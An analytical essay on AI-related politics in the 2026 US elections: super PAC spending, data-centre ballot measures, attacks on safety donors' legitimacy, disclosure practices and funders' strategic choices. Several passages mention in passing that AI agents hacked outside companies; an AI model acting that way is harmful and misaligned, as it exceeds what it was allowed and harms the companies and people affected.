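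The committees also chose vulnerable opponents. If similar candidates lost 80% of the time without any AI money against them, a perfect record would be fairly unusual, with a probability of about 9% across eleven independent races (0.8^11) or 11% across ten. If they lost 90% of the time, a perfect record would be unremarkable, with a probability of about 31% across eleven races or 35% across ten.

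The races were not independent either, because one national swing affected nearly all of them. Suppose that before the election a weak and a strong Democratic wave were equally likely, and that each target would lose 60% of the time in a weak wave and 95% of the time in a strong one. Each target's overall chance of losing would then be 77.5%. If the races were independent, ten targets would all lose about 8% of the time. With a shared wave, they would all lose about 30% of the time, because a strong wave would defeat nearly all of them at once. Since the wave was strong, the chance in this example rises to about 60%.

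The tenth target was a Democrat, Jimmy Gomez, who lost his House seat in Los Angeles. A swing to Democrats can't explain his defeat, so it is the best evidence that the committees made a difference. But it is only one race, and an unpopular incumbent can lose for local reasons.

The sums were also small in some of these races. Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout, which could matter in a close House race. But Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million for its whole campaign, a sixteenth of what crypto interests spent in Ohio alone. Counting winners can't show whether the campaigns worked, because the committees may have chosen opponents who were likely to lose anyway. A useful test would compare the fall in the targets' vote with the fall for similar Republicans whom the committees ignored.

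### Did voters care about AI?

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Yet less than 0.5% named either as their most important issue in a New York Times/Siena poll shortly before the election, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Was this the AI election?*

The Siena pollsters let people give any answer, but only one, whereas voters in the exit poll could call AI a major factor along with the economy, health care and Trump. The exit poll also named AI in the question, which prompts people to think about it. In a Blue Rose Research survey that Rogelberg cited in June, AI had risen faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

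Neither poll shows how many people voted differently because of AI. Hashim thinks AI didn't decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, which fits the party pattern in the results better than the 56% figure does. He runs the publication that maintains the safety-friendly side's favourite tracker. Before the election, the industry's own groups had made a similar argument, that safety groups would claim credit for victories they hadn't caused.

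The issue was still useful to candidates. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran adverts against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Candidates don't usually spend advertising money on a subject they think will hurt them. An issue can reinforce what voters already feel about a party without changing many minds.

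### Why did data centres do so badly?

Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures on 3 November. Most of these measures were not about AI policy in general. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) sorts them by what they would have done.

| What was on the ballot | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full or partial bans | 17 | All passed |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | All passed |
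| Other limits or statements of opposition | 7 | All passed |
| Rezoning, approvals or statements of support | 13 | All failed |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Failed, the industry's one win |

The results are very consistent, but the 41 contests were not all separate tests. Four of the failed measures concerned rezoning in one Ohio city, Wilmington. Bans also tend to reach the ballot in places where opponents are already organised. In 13 contests, though, voters rejected something that would have helped or endorsed data centres, and voters had also sided against data centres in all six earlier local votes that year.

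*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control among the main reasons people voted this way. Like the office workers who pushed for smoking bans, residents near a proposed site have enough at stake to organise without a rich donor. Unlike a congressional election, a ballot measure also lets them vote on the issue without abandoning their party.

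The votes may slow the industry's construction plans, but they are weak evidence of demand for safety tests of AI models. Someone who objects to a data center's noise and a higher power bill might be satisfied if the developer moved the project to another county. The safety movement gained many potential allies, but their main concern is different from its own.

### Did the threat stop working?

Leading the Future's founders hoped to make politicians afraid to regulate AI, but by October some of its own donors had backed away. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Transformer's own coverage of the super PAC helped fuel the staff revolt that led Greg Brockman to withdraw his second $25 million. They think Brockman and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had underestimated how angry the staff would be.

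A spokesman for another donor, the investor Ron Conway, said Conway regretted giving at all. Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on the Bores race. A group that wants to frighten legislators needs to show that it can defeat them, and most of the races Leading the Future chose did not show this.

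The behaviour of candidates makes it unlikely that spending was low because the threat had already worked. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign and won a state Senate seat. In Michigan, the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligent AI and won his Senate race. Fortune (2026) reported that the industry's spending became a "lightning rod" in the March primaries in Illinois.

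In 2026, legislators had less reason to fear attacks from the AI industry for supporting regulation. An attack looked unlikely once Leading the Future had picked one prominent opponent and moved on. It also looked less damaging, because the attack on Bores had helped turn him from an outsider into a contender. Regulation also became more popular after AI agents hacked outside companies. Safety donors helped limit the damage by promising to defend targets, but the growing popularity of regulation probably mattered most and owed little to them.

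The industry's threat could recover if voters lose interest. Leading the Future said it was committed to "a multi-cycle effort", with 2028 as the real test, and its unspent money would be more useful with a less hostile public. Nobody can count the legislators who stayed silent in 2026 because of the threat, so it's unclear how much it achieved before it weakened. But it didn't stop members of Congress from proposing stronger AI bills in December than any they had proposed in June.

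## Why does donor money draw attacks on legitimacy, and do they work?

A legitimacy attack is an argument that people should discount advocates because of who funds them, whatever the merits of their case. AI safety groups are easy targets because they rely on a few rich donors and many of the grants are public. Such an attack can hurt a safety group more than a company, because people already expect a company to argue for its own interests.

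Critics have claimed, often all at once, that donors manufactured the public's concern about AI, that a few rich people are buying policy, that the donors profit from the rules they support, and that the advocacy groups hide their sponsors. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a safety rule could be a good idea even if all four were true.

### How have the attacks changed since 2023?

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) recounts that each of the three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, plan AI legislation had a fellow. Richard Blumenthal, who was working on a licensing plan for AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

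These critics thought the money helped the industry. They feared the fellows would turn Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies immediately. Open Philanthropy had also reportedly given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Two years after this criticism, Open Philanthropy's critics were accusing it of trying to cripple the industry.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowship, started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon says that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology and lets the host offices direct the fellows' work. It has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and some have published criticism of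 apocalyptic arguments about AI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, nonetheless calls the arrangement a conflict of interest. Horizon's reply answers the suspicion that donors give the fellows orders, but a donor who pays only for technology specialists still influences what a busy office has time to work on.

In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, the company used subpoenas to seek funding information from small nonprofits that had criticised its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that a sheriff delivered one to the home of Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin. In it, OpenAI requested information about Encode's funders and any contact with Musk. Calvin says the company also demanded his communications with California lawmakers about SB 53, the state's AI transparency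 bill. The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, received a nearly identical subpoena.

OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, added that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit. Calvin replied that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it. It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask about Musk's money, but that doesn't explain why it needed a nonprofit's messages to legislators about a bill. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

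In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traced the claim to research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who at that point put the donors' spending at more than $1 billion and called the resulting movement "top down." Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders of both parties see the risks.

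The largest campaign began in mid-September 2026, after AI agents had hacked outside companies and several AI executives had called for slower development. Trump called the idea that AI would take over "a hoax", and the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

Effective altruism dates to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started asking people to pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Its followers have supported causes such as malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. Those known as longtermists prioritize preventing catastrophes that would harm future generations, and many of them worry about AI.

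A memo by one of Trump's political advisers then circulated in the White House. It claimed effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario Amodei as one of the movement's builders, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. It also accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to its interest in animal welfare.

Amodei has ties to effective altruism but did not found it. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic. Many of the company's early staff and funders had similar connections. Both Amodeis say they are not effective altruists, although they had good reason to distance themselves, with a stock market listing approaching and a hostile White House.

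Conservative outlets extended the attack to groups that present themselves as neutral. In the Washington Examiner, Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) linked such groups to Anthropic. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticised METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, partly because its chief executive had advocated open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR's tests are accurate.

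Critics on the left attacked effective altruism for a different reason. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their wealth and power. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

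### Did donors manufacture the concern?

Sacks's main evidence was a survey in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, a gap he attributed to "propaganda money". But Stanford University's AI Index, which published these figures from an Ipsos survey, also reported 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. Neither has had an advocacy campaign on the American scale.

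The timing of the change in American opinion doesn't fit Sacks's theory either. Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, almost the same as a year earlier. The figure was 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. Most of the increase came just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the figure then levelled off while donors kept spending.

The public also has different worries about AI than the donors do. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, cites a randomised study of 3,467 British adults who read about various AI harms. Their willingness to act was lowest for human extinction, at 14 out of 100. The essay adds that about 300 people came to the largest protest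 by PauseAI, an international group that campaigns on extinction risk. A petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures.

Donors probably helped spread the specific idea that AI could destroy humanity. In 2023 the donor-funded Center for AI Safety organised a one-sentence warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. But calling this fear "manufactured" is damning only if the warning was false or the people behind it didn't believe it. California's anti-smoking adverts were also meant to worry people, and the danger they described was real.

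Industry groups have gone further in creating the appearance of public support. In February 2026 Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, announced that it had signed up more than 500,000 "grassroots advocates", according to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026). Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had recruited them mainly by spending $500,000 to $600,000 on online adverts, or roughly a dollar per sign-up.

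The names on Build American AI's list appear to belong to real people, but some may not know what they joined. One advert told viewers that "Congress must act now", which could attract someone who wanted strict regulation. Stand With Crypto, a group created by the exchange Coinbase, used a similar method, and its membership list helped lobbyists talk about "crypto voters" instead of a few executives. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First Action, called Build American AI's list "vaporware".

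In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Tyler Johnston (2026) also found suspiciously similar posts from more than a dozen conservative influencers attacking a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The similarities suggest coordination but don't prove that anybody paid for the posts. Johnston founded the Midas Project, so he is on one side of this fight too.

### Are a few rich people buying policy?

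The most serious charge is that donors hold power without being accountable for it, because this can be true even if they are right and honest. In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich argues that large-scale philanthropy is a form of power that deserves scrutiny more than gratitude. Voters can't remove a philanthropist, and customers can't take their business elsewhere. Taxpayers also subsidise the donor's choices, since a $1 million gift to charity can save an American in the top tax bracket up to about $350,000 in federal tax.

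Reich does think foundations can be good for democracy. Because they answer to neither voters nor shareholders, they can pay for risky, long-term experiments that governments and companies avoid. The public can then decide through ordinary politics whether to adopt the results. On this view, funding research on AI risks when few politicians cared about them is among the best uses of donor money. Paying the salary of someone who helps a senator write the law is harder to defend, because it gives the donor a part in the public's decision. Super PAC gifts aren't tax-deductible, so the complaint about subsidies doesn't apply to them, but the complaint about power does.

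Emma Saunders-Hastings, another political theorist, judges a gift partly by the relationship it creates. In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), she argues that even a generous and effective gift can be objectionable if it gives the donor authority over matters that citizens should settle as equals. She also objects to donors who treat recipients as needing direction. A donor therefore can't answer her just by proving that mandatory testing would save lives, because it also matters whether the people on whose behalf the donor acts have any say.

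Defenders of donor money usually reply that politics would be even less equal without it. Companies would still have lobbyists, but most diffuse interests would have none, as Mancur Olson's theory predicts and Jack Walker's survey of citizen groups suggests. If an AI company can pay for a hundred meetings with senators, a donor who pays for ten on the public's behalf makes the result more representative.

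That reply is strong against anyone who would restrict philanthropists but not companies. It is a weaker defence of whatever philanthropists choose to do, because almost any rich person can claim to speak for an unorganised public. Marc Andreessen could argue that millions of patients would benefit from medicines AI might discover, and that they have no lobby either. He and the safety donors would both be choosing which neglected people to represent.

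The main disagreement is about what entitles a donor to speak for others. Reasonable evidence would include polls, members who can remove a group's leaders, or allies with constituents of their own. Polls about regulation in general support safety donors' claim to speak for others, but their groups' membership gives it little support. These donors look more representative when they join parents' groups and state officials than when they work alone on extinction risk. Nobody can consult future generations, so a longtermist donor who claims to represent them has to rely on argument alone.

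Industry donors also do poorly by this standard, so the objection to billionaires buying policy applies to both sides. Three households supplied most of Leading the Future's money, and Build American AI's supporters gave their contact details but did not vote on its policies.

### Do the donors profit from the rules?

Some donors could profit from the policies they fund because they own shares in Anthropic. This charge is strongest for export controls on advanced chips. The Washington Examiner found that Horizon had profiled two fellows who worked on export controls, one of them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Neither the fellows' work nor the donors' shares proves a profit motive, and many national security officials support the controls for their own reasons. But a funder with such shares should expect questions about its motives.

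Some safety groups have publicly attacked Anthropic, which fits badly with the claim that they are a front for the company. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety joined *The MisAnthropic Statement*, according to the center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The statement accused Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Its signatories included Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

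The Center has received millions of dollars from Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy, which holds Anthropic shares, so this is fairly good evidence that the money doesn't control what the Center says. Whether the Center gets another grant will be a stronger test. It may also have a different conflict of interest, because its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised Musk's xAI, an Anthropic rival.

The profit motive is much plainer on the industry side. Leading the Future's main donors make money from AI, and so do the venture capitalists who have led the criticism of safety donors, including Sacks. If a financial stake discredits an argument, that objection applies more strongly to them than to the safety donors.

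### Who hides their sponsors?

The safety side has a worse record on donor disclosure than it should. Public First Action, which lists accountability and transparency first among its AI policy issues, had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs by spring 2026, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. The money could not have been Anthropic's, because Anthropic had barred the use of its gift in elections. Leading the Future, by contrast, names everyone who gives to its super PACs.

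Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who gave $500,000 openly, said the anonymous arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is, but that is a poor defense for a movement that asks companies to disclose more than the law requires.

The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* warned that Anthropic, a federal contractor, could evade the ban on contractors' election spending by giving anonymously to Public First. Anthropic instead announced its gifts.

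Humans First, which presents itself as a populist movement against AI, is a less flattering case. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* says that two people who worked at the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group without advertising the connection. The Dossier is a partisan newsletter, and its claim that the group exists to censor people goes well beyond that evidence. But if it is right about the founders, Humans First should have disclosed the connection to the conservatives it was recruiting.

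Other accusations stretch the idea of a front group too far. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report from the conservative group Bull Moose Project, includes the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute among donors' "front groups", although both campaign openly under their own names. The $43 billion consists of $5.9 billion already spent and $37.8 billion in pledges, according to the New York Post's account, which Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes and calls deceptive. On those figures, about 86% of the total has been pledged but not yet given.

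Donors also fund journalism about AI. The Tarbell Center pays for fellows in newsrooms, and NBC disclosed that one fellow's salary came from Tarbell, which gets some of its money from the Future of Life Institute. Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, whose criticism of Public First Action suggests that its coverage is independent of its donors. When Transformer asked Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's director, to comment on a story, he listed the publication's funders and accused them of an "ideological crusade", according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*.

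Build American AI doesn't have to name its own donors, and neither does Innovation Council Action, a group that planned to spend $100 million promoting Trump's AI agenda. Sacks publicly welcomed that group's launch, according to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*, only months after he condemned the money behind AI safety.

Leading the Future is open about its donors but not about where their money goes. Its two sister super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, each paid more than 90% of their spending to a single new Delaware company. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* reports that Think Big paid 96.8% of its spending, over $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. Both companies were registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI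 Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). By late October the network had sent more than $30 million through such companies, according to The Intercept, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Campaign Legal Center has complained to the FEC that this breaks the law, because super PACs must report who actually supplies their adverts and other services. Without the suppliers' names, it is hard to check, for example, whether a super PAC shares consultants with a candidate it must not coordinate with. But a voter who wants to know who is trying to influence her needs the donors' names more, and the industry's super PACs disclose more about their donors.

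### Do voters discount a message once they know who paid?

Attacks on a group's legitimacy over its donors work somewhat, at least in experiments. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), the political scientists Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler showed people political adverts online and varied what they learned about the sponsor. An attack advert from an unfamiliar group worked better than one from a candidate. Disclosing the group's donors removed that advantage, but the advert still had some effect.

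Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky similarly found in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013) that people who learned about the donors behind an attack advert became more supportive of the candidate it attacked.

Experts also judge research by who funded it. In a 2012 study, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying each trial's quality and stated funder. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when industry had paid for the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had, even if the trial was rigorous. Companies therefore also have reason to fear disclosure of their funding.

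These experiments probably overstate the effect of attacking AI donors. Participants saw the funding information and gave their reactions soon afterwards, whereas most voters never read a campaign filing. People may also remember a warning about AI after they have forgotten who gave it. The experiments concerned attack adverts and drug trials, not philanthropists who support a policy that most voters already like.

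Polls after the September attacks show no fall in concern. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) thinks that anti-AI feeling grew, and cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. One poll taken so soon can't show that the attacks backfired, because AI agents had just hacked several companies and executives were issuing their own warnings. But if the attacks were meant to calm the public, there is no sign that they worked. Telling people that a little-known movement is behind their worries does little to change their minds about data centres or jobs.

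### What about officials, staff and grantees?

The White House memo was written for a much smaller audience. Curi and Caputo report that it was written with Trump in mind, and a senior official told them that advisers had discouraged a meeting months earlier because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. Legitimacy attacks may work better on officials like these, who choose whom to meet and worry about how their own side will see it. For example, a Republican senator who agrees with a safety group might still not want to be photographed with it.

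The attacks have not stopped officials from adopting the groups' ideas. In September, Foundation for Freedom Online warned against putting outside safety evaluators inside AI companies. By early December, the administration was ordering frontier developers to hire outside auditors. Officials seem able to adopt a group's proposal while rejecting the group, which is tolerable for a donor who cares about policy but bad for an organisation that needs access.

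The fellowships also continued after Politico exposed them, and several Horizon fellows went on to permanent government jobs. An attack can draw criticism from the attacking company's own staff, as when Achiam protested OpenAI's subpoenas.

Small grantees are probably the most vulnerable because, unlike large foundations, groups like the Midas Project lack the lawyers and time to answer a subpoena. Johnston has said that his group struggled to get insurance after its subpoena. As with the complaints against anti-smoking officials in the 1990s, such attacks can also lead groups that nobody has accused to drop projects to avoid similar treatment.

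Encode kept campaigning after its subpoena and was among the groups fighting preemption in late 2025. Calvin and Johnston also won public sympathy by describing what happened to them. A group that kept quiet would have left no such record, so the visible cases probably make the attacks on grantees look less effective than they are.

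## What choices do AI safety funders and groups face?

Safety donors could have far more money to spend before the 2028 elections, and the groups they fund disagree about how to use it. The 2026 results do little to resolve that disagreement, because the national swing to the Democrats explains most of them.

### Help friends or punish opponents?

Public First helped friendly candidates in both parties. Gage summarises its camp's view as "both parties have to own the issue". In July 2026 its advocacy arm announced a $15 million project to build Republican support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The main reason for the strategy is that Democrats can't reach 60 Senate votes alone. If the strategy is wrong, donors will have paid to elect Republicans who praise safeguards but vote with a president who opposes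 them.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together tried to defeat candidates they saw as allies of the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance started in June as a $5 million super PAC (Constantin 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). Its first general-election adverts cost $1.2 million and opposed two Republicans and a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported (Curi 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Tomorrow Together spent $2.5 million on adverts against two Republican senators (Gold 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*).

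Guardrails Alliance wants to make AI money "politically toxic". If candidates believe the industry's support loses them more votes than it wins, they will ask the industry not to support them. The strategy uses the same kind of deterrence as Fairshake's attack on Katie Porter, but aims it at candidates the industry supports.

The main objection to attacking industry-backed candidates is that it may help elect opponents of regulation, because a candidate's backers are a poor guide to how he will vote. Hashim and Irwin found that in autumn 2026 Leading the Future's network spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act. Neither group that attacks such candidates targeted him, but a strict rule against industry-backed candidates would have required it. Candidates also can't refuse a super PAC's help, since the law requires super PACs to act independently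 of them. An industry group could therefore provoke attacks on a supporter of regulation by buying adverts in his favour.

Judging candidates by what they promise would be safer. In October, the group Guardrails Action wrote to politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). A candidate can pass that test by changing position, which is what the donors want.

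Punishing candidates could also turn AI regulation into a Democratic cause, since nine of the ten targets were Republicans. Bills would then stall in the Senate, and if a law did pass with only Democratic votes, Republicans could later repeal it, as they did many of the 2022 clean-energy credits. Different groups can pursue both strategies at once, but a Republican senator may not distinguish between them after one spends millions against his colleague.

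### Experts or members?

Most AI safety funding goes to specialists. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. That is about 38 times the total that PauseAI, a protest group seeking an international treaty to pause the most advanced AI development, had spent by mid-2026.

PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023. It had national groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. In June 2026 it had enough money to last until October, and it estimated that it needed $300,000 a year to survive. Its British chapter costs about £100,000 a year. PauseAI's global organisation paid all of that until mid-2026, but chapters now have to raise their own money, according to Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK. The French chapter, the first to support itself, has just over 100 paying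 members.

ControlAI, which wants an international ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), relies more on its staff. It says that with fewer than 15 staff, it persuaded more than 110 British lawmakers in about a year to recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. By May 2026, after about 160 meetings, it had 125 supporters.

It also has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, a quarter of them in Britain. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimates that the British subscribers sent lawmakers over 10,000 emails, which directly won only five to ten supporters. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, whereas staff needed one or two meetings. The emails may have made some lawmakers more willing to accept a meeting, but on this evidence meetings are a much better way to collect signatures.

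A lawmaker risks very little by signing, though. Voters matter more when a lawmaker has to defy her party or a large employer. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support.

ControlAI's leaders want to expand greatly. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that $50 million a year would give them a "concrete chance" of achieving a ban in the next few years, though they are the people who would spend the money. That budget is about what four big technology companies spent on lobbying Congress in 2025. In the United States, ControlAI says it has given more than 100 congressional briefings and helped people send 195,000 messages to officials.

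Two recent essays argue for spending more on engaging the public. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Gates founded a grassroots group, so this isn't a neutral judgement. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, thinks the public could have more influence than the AI companies. He says most people already want AI developed more carefully but don't yet consider this extremely important.

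Some insiders fear what a mobilised public would demand. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, describes people who think of the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god one could awaken". She thinks the danger is small and that too little regulation would be far worse than too much. PauseAI plans for this risk. It lists violence and mission drift among the ways it could fail, and it can withdraw a chapter's right to use its name.

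That control protects the message but weakens PauseAI's claim to represent people. Its global body is a *stichting*, a type of Dutch foundation that has no members. Volunteers can advise the leaders but cannot vote to remove them.

Donors who rely on experts may repeat the mistake that Skocpol saw in the climate campaign. But recruiting members takes years, and other people may write the law in the meantime. Experts already get most of the money, so the next dollar would probably do more if it went to organisers, though nobody has measured this. Donors could test it fairly cheaply by paying organisers in some congressional districts and comparing those districts' representatives with similar ones elsewhere.

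### Broad alliances or a narrow demand?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that talk of existential risk is often "disconnected from people's material realities". It wants campaigners to work with unions, data-centre opponents and environmental groups on how AI affects people's bills, jobs and neighbourhoods.

Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* warns that safety is "a very junior partner" in such alliances. Its example is a March 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The bill would ban new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains and stop it raising electricity prices, but it does not define "safe". Sanders spoke at length about existential risk when he announced the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and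 electricity costs.

Anton Leicht, an analyst who favoured the preemption deal in the Great American AI Act, argues that safety advocates will lose when their aims conflict with those of labour and environmental groups, because those groups have bigger lobbies and constituencies. The distrust is mutual. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development".

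A broad alliance could win a policy that backfires, such as an American ban on data centres, which might move AI development to countries with weaker rules. Partial allies can also make separate deals, as Blackburn did for a day in 2025 when she accepted a moratorium on state AI laws that exempted child-safety laws. But a narrow alliance can fail too. Safety groups had few powerful allies on SB 1047 and lost.

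One compromise is to work with many groups on a single demand. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies did roughly this in their September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, which called for strong federal rules on top of state ones. They mentioned children's chatbots and whistleblowers only as subjects for further action. Protecting state laws helps almost every group that signed, whatever its cause, so they have a reason to stay together. They could also promise in writing not to accept an exemption that protects only their own issue.

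Joint declarations are easier to arrange and probably achieve less. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute (part of America's main union federation), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Christian groups, ControlAI and PauseAI. The list shows which groups are willing to appear together, but signing doesn't oblige a union to lobby for model testing. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations and does a wider range of work, from policy to building its own AI systems. Its founders include the businessman Frank McCourt and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, so critics could easily describe it as another donors' project.

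### Whose money should a group accept?

Some groups refuse AI companies' money outright. In spring 2026 several child-safety groups left the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition after they realised that OpenAI was funding it, Transformer reported. Around the same time Common Sense Media, which advises parents on children's media, asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for $10 million a year to fund an institute on children and AI. It still criticised the industry in September, when it signed the letter to the Senate that said AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules".

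Anthropic required Public First Action to keep its gifts out of elections, a condition that protects Anthropic's reputation more than the group's independence. To protect its independence, a recipient could set its own conditions, such as publishing the grant agreement, denying the donor any right to review its work before publication, and explicitly reserving the right to criticise the donor.

Gifts from individual staff are less worrying, because no single employee can set a group's policy and many employees disagree with their employers. Guardrails Alliance takes such gifts and still attacks the industry. But staff gifts depend on the employer's share price. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how groups would cope if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One person who replied cited an estimate from Anthropic's model Claude that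 the chance of this is 10%, and would have guessed higher.

A group that wrongly refuses this money gives up what may be the largest new source of funds for its cause, but one that wrongly accepts it loses credibility and may soften its criticism without noticing. Whether a group should accept probably depends on its work. An organisation that judges whether a company's models are safe shouldn't take money from that company or its staff. A group that organises parents can take some staff donations with much less risk if it discloses them.

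### Which safeguards can outsiders check?

Publishing donors' names is the simplest safeguard. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists every gift of $70,000 or more with its date and amount, and sometimes its purpose. The list lets readers see how much Epoch relies on Coefficient Giving, though it doesn't make Epoch independent of that funder.

A cap on any one donor's share is useful only if the group publishes the percentage and a deadline for meeting it. Without a deadline, the group can stay above the cap forever, but a very short deadline may force it to turn down money it needs or shrink its budget to meet the cap.

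Multi-year grants let a group publish something its donor dislikes without losing the funding for next year's salaries. If the grant agreement is public, outsiders can check how long the grant lasts and whether the donor can cancel it early. A donor whose wealth is in AI shares can go further by selling enough of them to pay the whole grant in cash upfront.

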